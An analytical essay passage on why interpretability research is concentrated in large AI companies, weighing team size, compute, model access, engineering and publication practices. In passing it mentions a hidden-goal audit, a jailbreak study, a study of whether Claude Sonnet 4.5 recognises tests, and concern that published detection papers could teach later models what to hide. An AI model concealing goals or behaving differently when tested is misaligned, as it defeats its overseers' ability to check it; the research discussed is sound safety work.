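Some teams inside companies are small. Six people wrote *Gemma Scope 2*. Anthropic's monthly notes include projects by three people. In one, from the May 2026 update, they tried to predict which features will steer a model by looking at the features' connections to later parts of the network. For the June update, another three people, in a fellowship programme, worked on a variant of the sparse autoencoder.

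Small teams can do this because others have already built the tools. Ameisen said on Latent Space that, with the infrastructure in place, going from a prompt to an attribution graph takes minutes, and he thought a follow-up study of one jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) had taken a few days. In the hidden-goal audit, according to Nanda, one person in New York with a sparse autoencoder found the answer before teammates on the West Coast had started work. The teammates then formed a separate team, which did less well.

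A large team therefore seems to matter most for building the tools. Outsiders also benefit when a company releases its tools. By mid-2025, one of the hosts of *Latent Space* had used a public dictionary to make his own "Golden Gate Gemma", without a proprietary model or a team. He had no single feature as clean as Anthropic's, so he amplified several, including ones for proper nouns and for the word "golden".

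Anthropic's Jacobian lens needs access to a model's weights but not much compute, since there is no dictionary to train. Three people reproduced part of the work on Qwen. Compute and team size barely matter for methods like this.

### What researchers say is holding them back

Ameisen and Nanda both say newcomers can contribute without much compute. Ameisen notes that many papers study open models, some small enough to run on a laptop, and Nanda says a free online notebook is enough to start. Both were encouraging people to join the field, and neither claimed small models could answer every question. Before he joined the team, Ameisen had worried that methods tested on one- and two-layer transformers would never work on a real model. Nanda described transcoders as "ludicrously expensive, even by the standards of SAEs".

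The precursors in the table suggest that small models are good enough for inventing methods. The best evidence that they aren't enough for every question is that Nanda's team failed to find rhyme planning in Qwen.

Casper and colleagues, by contrast, argue that outside auditors need deeper access. Their view is compatible with Ameisen's, because auditors, unlike people inventing a method, can't choose which model to study.

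Anthropic argued in 2024 that engineering would be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability research. Its early papers had needed relatively little engineering, and the team invested in infrastructure only as experiments made it more confident that sparse autoencoders worked. Ameisen similarly says that having an idea is usually not the hardest part. In his experience, the most productive people are those who can test an idea quickly, and a lot of that ability is engineering skill. The contributions statement in *Scaling Monosemanticity* includes a long list of infrastructure work, which is consistent with this view.

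If engineering is the bottleneck, talent and team size are hard to separate, because a company can get more engineering by hiring either more engineers or faster ones. It also matters how the engineers are organised. Anthropic says in its job notice that "the highest-impact AI research will be big science", and that it works as one team on a few large projects. In university research groups, each doctoral student is usually responsible for a separate thesis, so a university with Anthropic's budget might still struggle to get 26 people to share one project.

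Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a research area can grow only as fast as its experienced members can hire and supervise newcomers. This favours organisations that already have many experienced people, and would slow down even a rich company that started late.

Other researchers think the choice of problem matters more than any of these resources. Google DeepMind urges researchers in industry and academia to choose tasks on which they can measure progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives the example of Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests, in which simple steering worked better than more complicated methods even though Anthropic had the people and compute for both. He advises researchers to start with the simplest method and use something more elaborate only if it fails.

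If Nanda is right, some of the most expensive results were not the most useful, and outsiders lost less by being unable to produce them. But even simple steering on Sonnet 4.5 required permission to change its activations, so his argument weakens compute and team size as explanations more than it weakens access. He also says he may be wrong and that some researchers should continue with the ambitious approach.

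### A field without an agreed measure of success

Sharkey and colleagues report that interpretability researchers have not agreed on which goals to pursue, how to judge success or even how to define interpretability. They write that the field has so far produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice. Critics they cite complain that researchers leave out comparisons with other methods and judge interpretability tools by a separate standard.

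The review also says that private companies have a great deal of influence on the field and have advanced it considerably with their money and research. But compared with universities, it says, companies publish selectively, often have financial conflicts of interest and may disclose less about their work. Five of the review's 29 authors worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from insiders, although the review warns that it may not reflect every author's view.

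Without an agreed measure, the "best-known" results are mostly those that attracted attention, and companies are good at attracting it. Ameisen says his colleagues drew each diagram in the attribution-graph papers individually, with help from data visualisation specialists. Nanda thinks the field produces an unusual number of flashy results and that people who hear about them often miss the caveats. Many of the 2023 and 2024 precursors in the table were just as important to the methods but had no public demo like Golden Gate Claude. Selecting results by fame therefore makes companies look more dominant than a list of important ideas would.

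Publicity can also lead people to overestimate what the field has achieved. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a British parliamentary inquiry that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black boxes, a claim that Sharkey and colleagues call false in their review.

### What companies don't publish

All of these comparisons depend on public information. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is a literature review of safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it can cover only published work. Arb Research warns that its figures are off by an unknown factor for the same reason. Companies do discuss what to release. Ameisen, for example, says that his colleagues debated whether papers on catching misaligned models might end up in the training data of later models, which could then learn what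 to hide. He says they have leaned towards publishing so far.

Unpublished work could distort the comparison in either direction. xAI or Meta may have studied its models privately, and a company that did so is not an example of one with access but no interest in using it. If Anthropic or OpenAI tried several expensive methods on its best models and published only the ones that worked, access would look more productive than it was, and an outside group that copied a published method would avoid most of the cost of finding it.
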